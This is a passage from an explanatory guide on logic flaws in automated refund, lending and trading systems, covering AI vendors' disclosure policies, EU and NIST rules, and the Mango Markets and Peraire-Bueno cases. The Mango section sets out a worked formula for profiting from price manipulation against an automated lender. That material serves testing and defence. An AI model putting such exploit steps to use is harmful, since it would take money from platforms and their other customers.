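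Live checks can't find a violation of a rule that nobody wrote, and a false claim can satisfy every invariant. So the shop should have reviewers check a random sample, and it should also watch for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in claims just below $200. When any of these checks reveals a new exploit, the tester adds it to the regression tests, which every later version of the system must pass.

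## Report the flaw and establish who is responsible

Customers and independent researchers sometimes find a logic flaw before the owner's testers do. The owner can repair it only if the finder has somewhere to report it and whoever reads the report agrees that it is a flaw.

### What AI vendors accept

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 companies that make AI products handle such reports. They took the companies from product lists by the research firm Gartner, then searched security contact files, bug-bounty platforms and the web for each company's policy. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%). About 40% paid for valid reports through a bug bounty, and 16% accepted reports without paying. The rest gave little more than a contact address.

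Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers sorted the relevant passages by type of flaw and by whether the company accepted reports of it. These are the main types:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| System integrity | 5 | 1 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
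| Prompt injection (planting instructions in the model's input) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but companies clearly prefer reports that name a broken security goal, such as one customer reading another's data. None of the named types covers a wrong decision caused by the code around a model, so someone who discovers a double refund would have to report it as a failure of integrity or authorization. One company accepts certain flaws only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data. That condition suits logic flaws because it considers the resulting action as well as the model's answer, but when a shop pays a refund twice, the only victim is the shop.

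The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, before typed decision models appeared. The sample leaves out companies that only use AI, so it provides little evidence about shops and banks. A company may also accept reports that its policy doesn't cover. For example, the maker of the coding tool Cursor fixed a prompt-injection flaw that let attackers run code, though its policy didn't mention AI.

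### A design choice or a vulnerability

The most common reasons for excluding AI flaws were that they had no demonstrable security impact (eight companies) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Google has a separate reward programme for abuse, while eight other companies, including OpenAI and Dropbox, direct AI reports to a channel that pays nothing.

Abuse of an intended feature is arguably a product matter. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting the grammar of abusive messages. A security team also can't decide how generous a refund policy should be, and a business may knowingly accept some losses. GitHub, for example, describes accepting a low risk as "a security/usability trade-off" in its policy.

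Nobody may end up responsible for the flaw if the security team closes the report because the feature works as designed, and the product team never sees the report or assumes that security is handling it. Piao and colleagues could not tell which department receives the reports that companies divert, and they leave that question to future research.

They also describe the view that a flaw should be judged by its outcome. A command that leaks customers' data exposes a vulnerability, whether the attacker exploited a database or a language model. By the same reasoning, a payment that breaks an invariant reveals a flaw even if every line of code works as its developer intended. "Expected behaviour" is a particularly weak reason for rejecting a report of a logic flaw, since exploiting one usually means using features as designed. OpenAI argues that model security issues don't suit bug bounties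 because developers can't fix them directly. That may be true of a model's weights, but developers can fix decision logic directly.

If an invariant is written down, the reporter and the owner can settle many disputes about whether a behavior is a flaw by checking if the system broke that invariant. Without one, the owner must first decide what the system should allow, which is a business decision. A named person should make that decision and accept responsibility for the losses if the feature stays unchanged.

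The CVE programme, which assigns numbers to publicly known vulnerabilities, covers behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy, even if the policy is unwritten and the code contains no error. Proofpoint's email filter received a CVE number for revealing its scores in the email header, although the company had put them there deliberately. AutoGPT received one for letting users skip a credit check. But many large vendors assign the numbers for their own products, so the company that made the design choice often decides first whether it is a vulnerability. A shop can fix a flaw in its own private refund code without creating any public record.

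### Write a report that is hard to dismiss

A reporter can prepare for the reasons that companies give for excluding AI flaws:

| Reason | Companies giving it | Evidence to include |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrable impact | 8 | The money or access gained, using the reporter's own account |
| Expected behaviour | 7 | The owner's rule and the outcome that broke it |
| Not reproducible | 5 | The number of attempts and successes |
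| Low risk | 4 | The cost of each use and how often someone could repeat it |
| No direct fix | 2 | The check or setting that would stop it |

A report on a split refund claim might state that three $200 claims on one $600 order produced three automatic payments, while a single $600 claim went to a human reviewer. It should leave out the model's scores unless they matter, because a reader who sees a score may send the report to the team that trains the model.

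The reporter may not know which company to contact. In HA-Jev's unlocked door case, TypeSafe supplied the model, but the application's developer wrote the faulty code. A report to TypeSafe would have reached people who couldn't fix it. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either forward reports to their model supplier or say which supplier they use and where to report problems. Forwarding is easier for the reporter, who can rarely tell whether the fault is in the model or the code.

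### What the law requires of operators

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It applies to the whole system, including its decision logic. It calls for resilience to faults that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems, and mentions backup plans and feedback loops. But the attacks it names, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model, mostly concern the model. Its security paragraph also refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit vulnerabilities. That may not cover a customer who splits a claim, because they are using their own account with the shop's permission.

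Article 15 doesn't cover many decision systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and credit scoring, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, but doesn't include shop refunds. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a traffic controller that uses a fixed formula may not be covered, even though one that uses machine learning is. The company that provides the system has most of the duties, but the company that uses it must follow the instructions and monitor how it works.

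The Act originally applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay because technical standards were late. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Operators should confirm the date for their system in the current text of the Act.

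The EU's rules for trading algorithms are much more specific. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has applied to investment firms since January 2018, whether or not their programs learn. Most of its duties have a counterpart in the refund shop:

| Duty of the trading firm | Counterpart in the refund shop |
|---|---|
| Test programs separately from live trading | Use a test copy |
| Test with twice the highest message volume of the past six months | Simulate a flood of claims |
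| Limit the value and number of orders before they leave | Limit automatic refunds per order |
| Be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once | Be able to pause automatic payments |
| Raise real-time alerts within five seconds | Check live payments for broken invariants |
| Compare its records with those of exchanges and brokers | Compare refunds with the payment company's statement |

The regulation clearly covers decision logic, since every duty in the table applies to what the program does, regardless of how it reached the decision. But its main purpose is to protect the market from the firm's program, and it gives less protection against outsiders who take the firm's own money. Norway's supreme court acquitted the people who exploited the trading program in the Timber Hill case. That program lost modest sums through trades that might each have passed the limits.

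Guidance from the US standards agency NIST is voluntary. In its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which covers whole systems, NIST asks organisations to check that their systems can fail safely, but it doesn't spell out tests for thresholds or stale approvals. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes attacks in more detail, but most of them are on the model and its data.

OWASP covers the subject in two guides, which are also voluntary. Its *AI Testing Guide* (2025) has separate parts for the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. The application part covers some of the code around the model but focuses mainly on planted instructions, leaks and unsafe output. The older *Web Security Testing Guide* has a chapter on business logic, with tests for skipped steps and for functions that users can repeat too often. This older guide treats the application as ordinary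 software, so a tester needs both guides and still has to add tests that check whether the model's answer belongs to the request and means what the code assumes.

### The Mango Markets case

These duties do not determine whether exploiting a flaw is a crime. The best-known American case on that question involves Avraham Eisenberg, who took about $110 million in cryptocurrency from the lending and trading platform Mango Markets in October 2022.

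Mango lent automatically against whatever a customer held there, using a fixed formula and no learned model. Eisenberg traded with himself in MNGO perpetuals, contracts whose value follows the price of Mango's own token. He also drove up the token's price on other exchanges, and Mango's software used the higher price to value his contracts.

Suppose a trader opens two accounts and has one sell the other *q* contracts at price *p*₀. If the price rises to *p*₁, the buying account gains *q*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) on paper and the selling account loses the same amount. The trader is no richer, but the platform sees an account with a large gain and lends a share λ of it. The trader withdraws the loan and abandons both accounts. If the deposits in the two accounts come to *D* and pushing up the price costs *K*, then

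profit = λ*q*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) − *D* − *K*

In an invented example, a trader holds 100 million contracts, and the price rises from $0.04 to $0.54, giving a paper gain of $50 million. The platform lends the trader 80% of that gain, or $40 million. After subtracting $10 million in deposits and the $4 million spent moving the price, the trader leaves with a profit of $26 million. The price then falls back, and the other customers' money that funded the loan is gone.

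The formula worked correctly on the price it received. The flaw was assuming that someone could sell a huge holding at a price set by a few purchases. A tester could have caught it by raising the price tenfold in a test copy and checking that no loan exceeded what the collateral would fetch in an immediate sale. Using an average price over several hours would make the attack more expensive, but the platform would then react slowly to a genuine fall.

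### A conviction and its reversal

Eisenberg called his actions a legal trading strategy. In 2024, a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (fraud committed through electronic communications). Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions on 23 May 2025, though not all for the same reason.

The judge vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the government justified the location by pointing to a contractor's staff in Manhattan who had helped to identify the manipulation, and to an investor in Poughkeepsie, New York, who had tried to withdraw money. The judge found that neither was an essential part of what Eisenberg did. The ruling did not decide whether the manipulation was legal, and Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's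 Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the government could prosecute those charges again.

The judge also found too little evidence that Eisenberg had made a false statement, and acquitted him of wire fraud. Mango had no terms of service and, in the judge's view, no rule that a borrower must repay. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" the judge wrote, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Eisenberg also hadn't lied about his collateral, because the platform measured its value itself.

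Prosecutors appealed, and in a brief filed on 22 December 2025 they argued that the judge had ignored important evidence. They said that borrowing ordinarily implies an intent to repay, and they cited Mango's user guide, which said that borrowers must pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid the loan. They also compared Mango's software to the programs that banks use to approve loans, noting that people controlled it and could pause it, as they did after the attack. The appeal court doesn't appear to have ruled yet. Eisenberg was serving a four-year sentence for an unrelated crime when prosecutors filed the brief.

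The comparison with a bank is persuasive up to a point, since lying to a bank's computer is still lying, but it doesn't show what the lie was here. The user guide is stronger evidence, because if it applied to Eisenberg, pressing "borrow" with no intention of repaying could count as a false promise. The appeal may therefore depend on whether a user guide can create an obligation that the software didn't enforce.

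Even after the acquittal, the defence that "the system allowed it" also has limits. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge didn't apply this reasoning to trades on other exchanges. The way a platform works may show what its users can expect of one another, but it doesn't entitle anyone to distort prices elsewhere.

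### Deception, authorisation and terms

A second case tested the same defence. Prosecutors accused the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno of taking $25 million in 12 seconds from automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain. According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, the brothers ran computers that add blocks of transactions to Ethereum. Their bait transaction led the programs to buy tokens that were hard to resell. They then used an invalid signature to make another component reveal the pending block, and changed the block so that the programs' money went to them.

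The defence said that a proposed transaction carries no promise about the order in which it will run, and that the software had no terms of service. When Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether Ethereum's penalty for the invalid signature worked like a rule, the brothers' lawyer called it only a "disincentive". Prosecutors replied that nearly every step was a trick. According to its specifications, the software was meant to prevent such changes, and its makers had fixed the bug within 24 hours. In a brief supporting the brothers, the DeFi Education Fund (2025), which promotes decentralised finance, accused the government of imposing "novel and retroactive rules" on software developers.

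The jury couldn't agree in November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025). A year later the judge acquitted both brothers (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the decision depended on a bug in the component that revealed the block, and that the false information the brothers sent had no effect on what that component did. If so, the lesson is that a false statement may not amount to fraud if it played no part in obtaining the money, which is a narrower claim than "code is law".

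At the refund shop, a customer who gets $18 by claiming that an intact mug is broken has deceived the shop, even though the software approved the payment. A customer who splits a genuine $600 claim into three has said nothing false, unless the form asks for the total loss. Cashback is harder to judge. Someone who keeps the reward after one ordinary return has probably deceived nobody, but a prosecutor might argue that 1,000 purchases made only to be returned were a scheme to defraud.

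In the United States, authorisation matters mainly under the law against computer intrusion. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database in exchange for money didn't break this law, because he had permission to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. By that reasoning, someone who uses a flaw to enter an administrator's account probably is an intruder and a customer who files strange claims through their own account probably isn't, though either could still have committed fraud.

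A lie is dishonest under any terms, but written terms can establish what a user promised. The refund shop should state on the claim form that all claims for one order count together and that customers must return cashback on refunded goods. Putting these rules only in a help page would invite the same dispute that arose over Mango's user guide. The shop should still enforce both rules in code, because a court case takes years and may recover nothing.

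People who test someone else's system for good reasons face the same legal questions, so they need permission first. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mention AI offer researchers some legal protection, compared with 18% of the others. A company's promise not to sue doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems the test affects. Written permission should therefore list the systems and accounts the tester may use, limit how much money may be moved, and include instructions for returning it.
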